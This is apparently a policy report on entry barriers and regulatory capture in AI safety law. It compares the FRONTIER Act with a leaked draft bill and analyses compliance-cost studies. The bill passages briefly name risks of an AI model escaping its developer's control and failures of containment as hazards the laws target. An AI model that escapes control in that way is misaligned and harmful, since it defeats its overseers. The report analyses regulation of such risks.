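Tennessee argued that a badly made casket might leak and spread disease, and that trained directors would treat grieving customers better. In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. The state set no standard for caskets and didn't require people to use one. The judges found evidence that licensed directors charged more for caskets, but none that their caskets were safer. In this report's terms, having no rule dominated the licence, because without the licence the risk from leaky caskets would have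 been the same and new sellers could have entered the market.

In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), Benedictine monks in Louisiana won a challenge to state rules on selling the plain wooden caskets they made. The rules would have required them to set up a funeral establishment, with a parlour for 30 mourners and embalming equipment, and employ a funeral director. Yet anyone in Louisiana could build a casket at home or order one from another state. The state's consumer law already forbade deceptive selling, so relying on existing law would also have covered the stated hazard.

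A third appeals court reached the opposite result on very similar facts. Oklahoma required casket sellers to hold a funeral director's licence, though less than 5% of the required education and training concerned selling caskets. In *Powers v. Harris* (2004), the court upheld the law, holding that a state may protect one of its own industries from competition as an end in itself unless a federal statute or a specific part of the Constitution forbids it. Judge Timothy Tymkovich agreed with the result but thought the court should have based it on consumer protection. The Supreme Court declined to hear either *Powers* or *St. Joseph Abbey*, so the appeals courts still disagree.

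The courts disagreed mainly about which aims are lawful. If protecting an industry is a lawful aim, a licence that does nothing about disease can still be rational. A rule can therefore survive in court even if another design dominates it as a safety measure. Even the courts that struck down licences used a lenient standard, which requires a challenger to rebut every reason the legislature might conceivably have had, so passing it is weak evidence that a rule fits the hazard.

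*Craigmiles* also draws a stronger conclusion than the counterfactual test allows. The judges inferred from the weakness of the state's explanations that the 1972 change was only an attempt to prevent competition. That may have been fair after a trial in which Tennessee had every chance to offer a better reason, but an analyst reading a bill hasn't given anyone that chance.

### The leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act

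AI bills seldom fail as plainly as the casket laws, because the hazard is serious and most provisions do something about it. A more typical case is the draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page text with an empty findings section, three possible titles, and penalties still in brackets or blank.

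The bill addresses a hazard close to the FRONTIER Act's, so the comparison is reasonably fair. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk, with the same minimum of casualties or damage as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, a somewhat shorter list than the FRONTIER Act's.

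| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can block a model** | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court in Washington, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| **On what proof** | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | A case that persuades the court without deference to Commerce |
| **For how long** | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | 45 days at first |
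| **Who can tighten safety standards** | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Congress |
| **State law displaced** | Duties on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | The same, plus state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary can issue a provisional order blocking a model after preliminarily determining that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is "present or impending". The order can cover development and internal use as well as release. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too close. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to show adequate evidence.

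A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model blocked, the Secretary must issue a final order with written facts and reasons, and make a new finding every 90 days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on a constitutional claim. If the Secretary blocked a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, a court might never consider whether the Secretary had been right. A company with several models on sale could probably survive the block, but a start-up with one model might not, so the limit on review burdens entrants even though the text treats all frontier developers alike.

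Under the leaked draft, a judge would have to rule before a model could be blocked. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an outside evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to either, and it would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't also require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. He thinks the draft would probably make a model harder to block than it is under existing law.

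Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, though the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the proposal to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and said it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and answers this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He notes that under the workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without notice to the employer. He also argues that frontier AI can cause irreversible harm, so the government should take a model down first and argue later.

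Mowshowitz seems right about speed, but June's export controls are a reason to take Cimino's worry about abuse seriously. Critics object that the draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model, but they tend not to mention that the FRONTIER Act does nearly the same. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

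Suppose we changed one feature, so that the Secretary's order took effect at once but expired after seven days unless a court looked at the evidence afresh and extended it. This design would stop a dangerous model sooner than the leaked draft would, and it would get a wrongly blocked start-up before a judge much sooner than the FRONTIER Act would. It isn't better than either bill in every respect, because a judge might release a model that the Secretary would have been right to hold, and under the draft no company loses a week of sales to a mistaken order. But it comes close enough that supporters of each bill should explain why they prefer their own version.

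**Updating the standards.** The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary review the minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks every year and update them where necessary. Hashim writes that under the leaked draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also displace state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law displacing many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that "can evolve in time".

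The draft also departs from the company's earlier position. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that regulators should be able to update rules to keep up with new developments. In October, Cimino took up four criticisms of the draft, including one about updating. His general defence was that the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law. Hashim reports that Cimino also suggested future proposals would deal with some of the problems.

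Fixed rules are predictable, and they keep officials from rewriting a standard to match what the largest companies already do. But AI changes so fast that a fixed standard will probably fit badly within a year or two, and Congress is slow to revise laws.

The FRONTIER Act is also rigid, because the Under Secretary can raise the coverage thresholds but can't lower them. The Under Secretary must set them to capture the developers who pose catastrophic risk, taking into account improvements in algorithms. Those improvements let companies build the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a company learned to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary couldn't extend the Act to cover it. The leaked draft, whose threshold starts at 10^25, would already cover that model.

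Both bills would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the FRONTIER Act's clause is meant to displace. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI, and their protections for minors. In return, a state attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue a developer for violations.

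The leaked draft of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring reports of incidents involving any "AI model", but its federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. A state apparently couldn't make the developer of a smaller, biology-only model report a loss of control, and no federal rule would require that report either. People debating the draft have mostly missed this gap. Limiting the ban to developers who owe a federal report would close it, but would leave smaller firms open to state duties.

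The leaked draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. This clause comes closer to being dominated than anything else in either bill. Removing only this clause could not lessen the hazard reduction and might increase it, because states would keep a power they might someday need. Entrants and incumbents alike would face some extra risk that a state would halt their models without good reason.

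Cimino made concessions on preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law), writing that it should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and come only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He promised new language clarifying that states keep a role in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. In December, the Chinese financial news report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (华尔街见闻, 2026) covered a post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also accepted that the preemption text was too broad.

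Cimino's remaining argument was that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't constrain regulation. That reluctance may explain why both bills preempt state law at all. It explains the extra clause less well, because the FRONTIER Act has a Republican lead sponsor and doesn't include the clause.

Hashim, who is otherwise scathing about the draft, says it improves on the FRONTIER Act in three areas: companies' security, failures of containment (a model getting out of the environment meant to hold it), and the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's framework to cover the security of model weights and requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but it has no provision specifically about automated research. A combined bill could take these parts from the draft and the emergency orders from the FRONTIER Act.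 It would put more duties on entrants than either bill alone, so it wouldn't be better in every respect, but someone mainly worried about the hazard would probably want it.

### Which form of capture the differences suggest

Most of the draft's disputed features would favor the companies it regulates. Models would be harder to block, no agency could tighten the standards, and states would lose a power. If the hazard requires a rule at least as strict as the FRONTIER Act, these differences suggest capture by weakening.

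In the Chinese commentary *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, 陈 (2026) argues that the draft is an entry barrier because established companies can adapt most cheaply, while latecomers must pay heavily to enter. But 陈 also notes that most start-ups would fall outside the proposed thresholds, and counts only five companies that would now meet them: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. A newcomer that became the sixth would pay after it had grown large. The court's role in blocking also protects small developers at least as much as big ones. These features make the entry-barrier argument look weak, though the cost of evaluations could change that.

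Even the weakening reading needs care, because Wei and colleagues define capture as an outcome and the leaked draft hasn't become law. Hashim also offers another explanation for the blocking provision, that a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch" is protecting itself. Such a company might sincerely want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department, but that would also serve its business, and readers can't tell from the text which reason mattered more.

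The comparison also depends on which design is used as the baseline. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, called the FRONTIER Act's June predecessor the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but still judged it "net-negative as written" because it would displace so much state law. Anyone who thinks the same of the July text should hesitate to use it as the measure of what the hazard requires.

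### How the choice of alternatives can rig the result

Bullock compared a federal bill with state laws, while Hashim compared one federal bill with another. A defender of the leaked draft could make it look strong by comparing it with the situation in a country that had no AI safety law. Each of these comparisons nearly determines the conclusion before the analysis starts, even though none is dishonest.

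An analyst can make a rule look good by comparing it with weak alternatives, such as doing nothing or banning the technology, or make it look bad by comparing it with an ideal that no real rule could match, such as free audits that are never wrong. If a proposal combines a good audit with a broad preemption clause, the audit's benefits can make the whole package compare well even if the clause would not on its own. Baselines also go out of date. A comparison written in June may use a description of existing law that omits a state law signed in July.

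One safeguard is to list the alternatives before rating any of them, and to let a supporter and an opponent of the rule each add one. Each entry should come with some evidence that it was available, such as a statute in force elsewhere, a published draft or a bill with sponsors. Political feasibility is harder to judge, because a sponsor who says nothing else could pass may be bargaining. It's better to keep a design that seems unlikely to pass, label it that way, and check whether including it changes the result.

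The ratings can also hide a choice of values, because the weight given to each criterion can decide which design wins. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, hold that no policy analysis is neutral, since someone has to decide what to measure and how to weigh it. They want those choices to be visible, documented and open to challenge. Suppose design A scores 8 out of 10 for hazard reduction and 3 for sparing entrants, while design B scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, B wins by 6 to 5.5. If hazard reduction gets 70% of the weight, A wins by 6.5 to 5.6.

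One design dominates another if it is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The dominant design ranks higher under any weights that give both measures some value, so people who disagree about how much safety is worth can still agree that it is better.

But they also have to agree on which measures to use. Requiring a court's approval before a model is blocked seems only to add delay if the measures are just hazard reduction and burden on entrants, but it may be worth the delay if protection against political abuse is a third measure. Before calling a provision dominated, the analyst should therefore ask its defenders what else it is for, and then check whether a milder version would serve that purpose equally well.

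## Measuring how compliance costs fall on large and small firms

Comparing two designs requires an estimate of what each would cost a small firm. Critics often say that an AI rule would crush start-ups, and supporters answer that it applies only to very large firms, but neither side usually gives figures. The arithmetic is simple, but good numbers are much harder to find.

### Fixed costs and costs that grow

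*Fixed compliance cost*, written F, is the part of the yearly cost of obeying a rule that doesn't grow with the size of the firm. Writing a safety framework is mostly a fixed cost. A fee on sales grows with the firm. If R is yearly revenue, and v is the growing cost as a share of revenue, then:

**Burden as a share of revenue = F/R + v**

Suppose, with invented figures, that F is $4 million a year.

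| Yearly revenue | Burden if v = 0 | Burden if v = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 10% | 10.5% |
| $500 million | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| $20 billion | 0.02% | 0.52% |

With v at zero, the smallest firm's burden is 500 times the largest firm's. Raising v to 0.5% cuts that ratio to about 20, but the gap between the two burdens is still almost 10 percentage points. The gap is a better guide than the ratio to the effect on competition, because the small firm has to make it up through higher prices or lower costs elsewhere.

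To sort the costs of a rule's duties into fixed (F) and variable (v), an analyst can ask whether a firm ten times bigger would pay more to comply with each duty. A safety framework would cost about the same. Incident reports would cost more if the bigger firm had more incidents. The cost of model tests depends on how many models a firm releases, which may have little to do with its revenue.

Across the American economy, compliance costs as a share of wages don't simply fall as firms get bigger. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated how much of each firm's wage bill goes toward complying with regulations. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, combined the ratings by occupation, and applied them to a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent 1.34%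 of its wages on compliance under their narrowest definition and 3.33% under their broadest, which includes tax work.

The share of wages spent on compliance was highest at firms with around 500 employees, 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1% of wages on compliance, mid-sized firms would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for differences between industries and states. It also appeared in 14 million job advertisements, where mid-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation.

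Trebbi and colleagues found evidence for two causes. Above 500 employees, firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists, as one would expect if much of the cost is fixed. Below 500, the burden rises as firms grow because they lose small-business exemptions. The researchers found no evidence that inspectors treating small and large firms differently played a role.

F/R describes a single rule that applies to every firm, but legislators have often used exemptions to cancel its effect on the smallest ones. An analyst of an AI rule should therefore look especially closely at firms just big enough to lose an exemption. The study can't show that entry is cheap, because it covers only existing firms. It also doesn't separately count the one-time cost of learning the rules and building compliance systems, which probably matters most to an entrant.

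### The jump at the line

If the rule exempts firms with revenue below $500 million, the threshold California uses for the heavier duties in SB 53, the firm with $40 million pays nothing and the firm with $20 billion still pays 0.02% of its revenue. But a firm that grows from $499 million to $500 million starts paying $4 million a year.

If that firm makes 10 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue, it would need about $539 million in revenue to make as much profit as it did at $499 million. A firm that expected to end up between those two figures would do better to stop growing, or to appear not to have grown.

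Phasing in the cost removes the jump. A fee of 1% of revenue above $500 million, capped at $4 million, would start at zero and reach the full amount at $900 million in revenue. This works well for fees, but some duties are hard to phase in because, for example, half a test for biological danger may be of little use.

The best-known evidence on how firms respond to a size threshold comes from French labour law. A firm with 50 employees must, among other duties, set up a works council and a health and safety committee and report detailed information about its staff to the labour ministry. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size increases, but they found an excess of firms just below 50 employees and a shortage just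 above.

Their model splits the cost much as the formula above does, with firms over the size threshold paying a fixed sum plus a surcharge on each worker's wage. Garicano and colleagues used the bulge, the valley and the shortfall of firms at all larger sizes to estimate that the laws cost about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, and that the surcharge mattered more than the fixed sum.

They also estimated how the laws affected firms and workers. The laws reduced demand for workers, which lowered wages. In the version of the model where wages adjust freely, profits at small firms rose by about 7%, because those firms paid the lower wages without bearing the new duties. Profits at large firms fell by more than 1%, and workers lost the most. A rule with a size exemption can therefore give small firms an advantage over large ones, the opposite of an entry barrier.

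The French research institute IPP seriously challenges this evidence in *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*. It compared the headcounts that firms declare with administrative data covering all employees, and the administrative data show no peak at 49 employees. Many firms apparently employed more people than they declared. IPP suggests that they could do this because the legal headcount is hard to calculate and isn't public, and misreporting costs little.

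If IPP is right, the size threshold led firms to misreport their size more than it limited their growth, and any estimate that assumes firms above the threshold obeyed the law needs caution. For a safety rule, under-reporting may be worse than staying small, because a firm that stays small may also limit the hazard, while one that hides its size avoids the duties without reducing the hazard. An AI developer could try something similar by moving revenue to a sister company, but the FRONTIER Act prevents this by counting the revenue and spending of affiliated companies.

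The EU has been trying to reduce jumps like these in its general business rules. According to *Progress on simplification* (2025), an EU factsheet, proposed changes to single-market law would let 38,000 companies grow without a sudden increase in obligations and save around €380 million. That is about €10,000 per company if those companies received all of the savings. Raising a size threshold helps firms near the old threshold, but firms still face a jump in obligations when they cross the new one.

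### Revenue or AI spending

Revenue is a poor measure of what a young, well-funded firm can afford. An AI lab may sell almost nothing for years while spending billions of its investors' dollars on training. The next table keeps F at $4 million and adds invented figures for yearly AI spending.

| Firm | Revenue | AI spending | F as share of revenue | F as share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
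| New lab with rich investors | $40 million | $2 billion | 10% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary software company | $500 million | $50 million | 0.8% | 8% |
| Large incumbent | $20 billion | $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.04% |

The lab has by far the heaviest burden relative to revenue, while the software company has by far the heaviest relative to AI spending. Exempting firms with revenue below $500 million would exempt the lab, which could easily pay and may well be training a more dangerous model, but not the software company. Exempting firms with AI spending below $500 million would do the reverse, and a firm would then face the jump in compliance costs when deciding whether to start a larger training run.

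Under the FRONTIER Act, people could make the same compliance cost look ruinous or trivial by choosing whether to compare it with revenue or AI spending. A firm at the bottom of the Act's large tier averages about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending a year. An extra cost of $4 million a year would be 24% of its revenue but only 1.2% of its AI spending.

AI spending can mislead too, because investors can stop funding it. A lab that spends $2 billion a year with six months of cash left is in a weaker position than its spending suggests. An analyst should report both shares and, for a young firm, how long its cash would last.

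### Delay, legal risk and scarce staff

Besides what a firm pays to comply, a rule can cost it money by delaying a release. Suppose a start-up has $36 million in the bank and spends $2 million a month. If it must wait three months for an evaluation before it can release its only product, it spends $6 million while waiting, which is more than the $4 million it pays to comply. A large incumbent might lose more in sales during the same wait, but it can keep selling its older models.

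Fines can weigh more heavily on small firms even when the law ties the fines to revenue. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The maximum fine is therefore 4% of annual revenue for a firm with revenue of €20 billion, but 50% for a firm with revenue of €40 million.

Legal risk can also change whom customers buy from. Websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising, video hosting and visitor measurement, and those vendors often handle personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 websites used during 2018. They visited each site through a connection that appeared to come from France, so that they would see what the users the law was meant to protect saw.

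One week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%, with three quarters of the drop coming within two days of the deadline. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors. Concentration in the vendor market, a measure of how far a few companies dominate it, rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. Johnson and colleagues found that the increase didn't depend on whether a site asked users for consent, so it seems to have come from websites' choices rather than users' preference for familiar names.

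A website might keep a large vendor because it trusts that vendor to obey the law, or because the vendor is better. The data can't separate these reasons. But if such trust is a common reason, a small vendor can lose customers even after paying every compliance cost. A hospital picking an AI supplier under a new safety law could choose the same way, and neither F nor v would include the sales that a start-up lost.

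The effect on the whole market had disappeared by the end of 2018, but concentration among advertising vendors was still 6.3% above its earlier level. A critic of privacy law can't fairly quote the 17% figure without adding this. The recovery doesn't prove that firms adapt cheaply, though, because regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw how little enforcement there was. The researchers also lacked a clean comparison group, since the law affected websites worldwide. The Marketing Science Institute and a programme on privacy economics at George Mason University funded the work.

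Trebbi and colleagues quote a 2014 letter in which the head of J.P. Morgan Chase told shareholders that the bank would add 13,000 employees in three years to support its regulatory and control work. A small bank needs far fewer compliance staff, but even one officer may take up a large share of its budget and have too little to do for half the day. The shortage of qualified staff may be worse in AI, because few people know both how to test a model and how someone might misuse biology. If a rule makes several large developers hire those people at once, other employers will have to pay more for them.

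### Products that never appear

A study of existing firms misses the companies that a rule deters from entering the market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimates this loss using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Over a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47%.

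The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the missing apps were not just poor ones. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that deters weak projects will deter some good ones too. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how developers and users behave to estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by about 32%.

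A response from researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the paper mostly measured Google's own removal of apps, not the effect of the GDPR. Google announced in December 2017 that it would begin removing outdated apps, the first clear-out on that scale in the store's ten-year history, and it was also getting better at detecting copied and junk apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, whose developers faced the same law, saw no similar drop. Europe produced less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to eliminate a third of the apps.

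The objection seems strong enough that nobody should quote "a third of apps" as the effect of the GDPR. It is weaker against the finding on new apps, although the response suggests that Google's tougher reviews and new search methods reduced their number too. The response does not claim that the GDPR had no effect.

Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. The survey avoids the problem of Google's clear-out because it asked developers what they themselves had done. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. Asked about the difficulties, 85% mentioned administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and 36% not knowing the details of the law. The survey reached only developers still in business, so it may understate the losses. It may also overstate them, because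 people who dislike a law may blame it for decisions they would have made anyway.

Neither GDPR study directly shows whether the regulation protects incumbents. A lost app doesn't necessarily mean a lost firm, because a large company can delete twenty apps with little harm to its business. To show an entry barrier, a study would have to link each lost app to its developer and compare small developers with large ones.

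### Estimates for AI laws

The best-documented dispute over the cost of an AI law began in 2021, after the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had already estimated the costs for the Commission with two consulting firms. It put the cost of complying at 17% for a high-risk AI system, such as one that decides who gets into a university, if the company wasn't already doing any of the required work. CEPS assumed that only about 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk.

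A much larger estimate soon made headlines. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Mueller wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies. The organisation proposing the law had paid for the earlier estimate.

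Both estimates used the same 17%. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the original researchers replied that Mueller had probably multiplied it by the highest forecast for all AI investment in Europe. That would treat every AI system as high-risk and assume that no company already checked its systems for accuracy. If they are right about the method, applying the 17% to a tenth of the investment reduces the €31 billion to about €3.1 billion, and subtracting the cost of work that companies already do reduces it further.

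Mueller expected a much larger high-risk share because the Act named sectors that made up more than a third of the non-financial economy. CEPS answered that the Act covered only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide admissions, but not all school software. CEPS has the better argument about the total cost. The Commission called the €31 billion estimate "flawed", Tech Monitor reported, but Mueller's think tank stood by it.

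Mueller's estimate of the cost to a single small firm, which is the figure that matters for entrants, is better supported. He put it at up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking one's own work, would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The highest setup cost plus one year of maintenance comes to €401,400.

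Commission staff left this cost out of their own assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), they reasoned that most companies making AI systems already had such procedures, so including it would be "misleading". CEPS likewise stressed that a company pays the full amount only if it has no system in place. Both points are sensible for the cost to Europe as a whole. But a start-up typically won't have a system in place, so an average over existing companies understates the cost to entrants.

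Mueller's example was a business with a turnover of €10 million. In the first year, €400,000 would be 4% of its turnover and about 40% of its profit. After that, the €71,400 for maintenance would be about 0.7% of turnover and 7% of profit. A company with a turnover of €1 billion would pay 0.04% of turnover in the first year for the same system.

Later writers tend to repeat these figures without the assumptions behind them. Haataja and Bryson warn in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission's assessment and the CEPS study are separate sources, because the Commission excluded some costs that CEPS had counted. Marino and Lane's *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites both the 17% and the €400,000. Both numbers describe the first draft of the law, which came before the EU added duties for developers of general-purpose models, so they can't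 show what a frontier developer pays.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expected the package to save €5 billion by 2029, a total that includes changes to privacy, cookie and data rules as well as AI. For the AI rules, Eunews (2025) reported that lighter technical documentation for small firms and "small mid-caps" (companies just above the usual size limit for a small business) would save at least €225 million a year.

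The Commission made these estimates for its own proposal, and both are of savings, so they don't show how much cost remains or how it is divided among firms. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (European Commission, 2025) describes the changes as technical and as preserving the same standard of protection for fundamental rights. An analyst could test the claim about protection by checking whether any regulator had used the documents that small firms would no longer have to write. The Commission has a general target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms, before the end of 2029 (European Commission, 2025). A fixed target gives officials a reason to cut useful paperwork as well as useless paperwork.

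The European Parliament approved the AI changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its *AI Act* (2026) lists the postponement of some obligations among the main effects. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels only gained time. Postponement saves money for incumbents and entrants alike, and it helps firms that have already paid to comply the least.

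Official cost figures for US state AI laws are harder to find. When California's legislative committees analyse a bill's fiscal effects, they estimate its cost to the state, such as the staff needed to handle incident reports, but not normally its cost to developers. California requires a full economic assessment for large regulations that its agencies write, but this requirement doesn't cover SB 53, which is a statute.

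California's assessment of its 2018 privacy law shows how compliance costs can be estimated by firm size. The assessment, which consultants prepared for the attorney general in 2019, put the initial cost of compliance at up to $55 billion. It assumed a cost of about $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. On those figures, a firm with 10 employees would pay $5,000 per employee and a firm with 10,000 would pay $200. A similar breakdown for an AI law, even a rough one, would settle much of the present argument.

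### Why unequal cost doesn't prove poor fit

An AI rule can burden small firms heavily and still fit its hazard, as drug approval can. Whether to exempt small firms depends on how the harm varies with firm size.

Suppose the firm with $40 million in revenue and the firm with $20 billion each have a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that does $50 billion in damage. The expected harm from each model is $50 million a year. If the rule prevents a fifth of that harm, covering either firm prevents $10 million in expected harm for $4 million in compliance costs. Exempting the small firm would save $4 million in compliance costs but add $10 million in expected harm, even though complying costs 10% of that firm's revenue and only 0.02% of the large firm's.

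Now suppose the hazard is fraud, and the harm grows with the number of users. If the large firm's model causes $50 million in harm a year and the small firm has one five-hundredth as many users, the small firm's model causes $100,000. Preventing a fifth of that harm is worth $20,000, which doesn't justify spending $4 million. An exemption is clearly right in this case, though it was a mistake in the first case with the same costs.

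The first case leaves out the possibility that the $4 million drives the small firm out of business, which could change the answer. Society would then also lose the firm's products and the pressure it put on its rivals' prices. Janßen and colleagues tried to measure this kind of loss. Covering the small firm is worthwhile only if the $6 million net gain is larger than that loss, so an analyst needs to estimate how likely the firm is to close as well as what it pays.

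Because attackers can switch models, an exemption may also cost more safety than the small firm's present share of the harm suggests.

High spending on compliance is not evidence that a rule works. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model a company that sells an AI system to a customer who can't easily switch to another. The company chooses to be just open enough to inspection to meet the official minimum, then reduces harm only as far as the risk of a penalty makes worthwhile.

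In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the company does nothing to reduce it. When the customer is firmly locked in and there is no independent audit, the company meets the visible requirement, but the chance of harm is still 37%. Making it easier for the customer to switch lowers the chance to 27%, and adding independent audits lowers it to zero. These numbers come from assumptions, not real companies, but the mechanism is plausible. Under a rule like this, a small firm could spend its full $4 million on paperwork without making anyone safer.

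When a small firm's model does pose the hazard, a legislator can lower the firm's compliance costs without exempting it. For example, the government could pay for testing at firms below a certain size, which would cover most of their F. Cheaper compliance methods would also help. Marino and Lane expect software to take over much of the work of checking and correcting AI systems, and argue that lower compliance costs would open markets to more competitors. That depends on who owns the software, because if the largest developers build it for themselves and don't sell it, their F will fall while an entrant's stays at $4 million.

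## Tracing who drafted the text

A clause that costs a start-up more than the hazard requires may have come from a lobbyist, or from an official who copied an earlier statute to meet a deadline. The cost estimate would be the same in both cases, but an analyst can sometimes tell them apart from drafting records, many of which are public.

### From drafts to requests

The work has five steps:

1. Collect every version of the text, including leaked ones, with its date and the name of whoever released it.
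2. Mark every change from one version to the next.
3. Match the changes to company letters, public comments, lobbying records and model bills (ready-made texts that interest groups offer to legislators).
4. Check who met the drafters before each change, and who had moved between the drafters' offices and the companies.
5. Ask who gained from each change and who lost.

The dates of drafts and letters help show whether a company could have influenced a change. Suppose the minister who raised a compute threshold a month after meeting AI executives had set it at 10^25 operations in the March draft and 10^26 in the June draft, and a company had written to ask for 10^26. If the company sent its letter in April, it may have caused the change, but if it wrote in July, it was endorsing a change already made. The analyst would then list the models that fall between the two figures. If the company's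 own models all exceed 10^26, the change exempted its smaller rivals and did not directly benefit the company.

The third step is usually the hardest, because American companies must disclose which federal bills they lobbied on and how much they spent, but not what wording they asked for. Letters are much better evidence, and occasionally a sponsor confirms that a change matches a company's request. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Senator Scott Wiener about SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California safety bill he had written. It asked him to drop a proposed state agency and limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The August version of the bill did both, and Wiener credited the company with several of the amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

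Records rarely show this clearly that a company changed a text, but these records don't show whether the August version would have reduced the hazard less than the July version. That depends on what the agency and the early lawsuits would have achieved.

### How software finds shared wording

One person can compare two bills by eye, but not a trade group's letters with thousands of bills. Text-matching software usually starts by cutting each document into short overlapping runs of words. Here are simplified versions of the incident-reporting rules in New York and California:

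- A developer shall report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A developer shall report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

Each sentence has 11 words, so it contains seven runs of five words. Five of those runs appear in both sentences. A common similarity score divides the number of shared runs by the number of distinct runs:

**5 / (7 + 7 − 5) = 5/9, or about 56%**

That is a high score for two rules that differ in a detail a compliance officer would care about, since California's deadline is five times as long. Someone still has to read the passages the software picks out.

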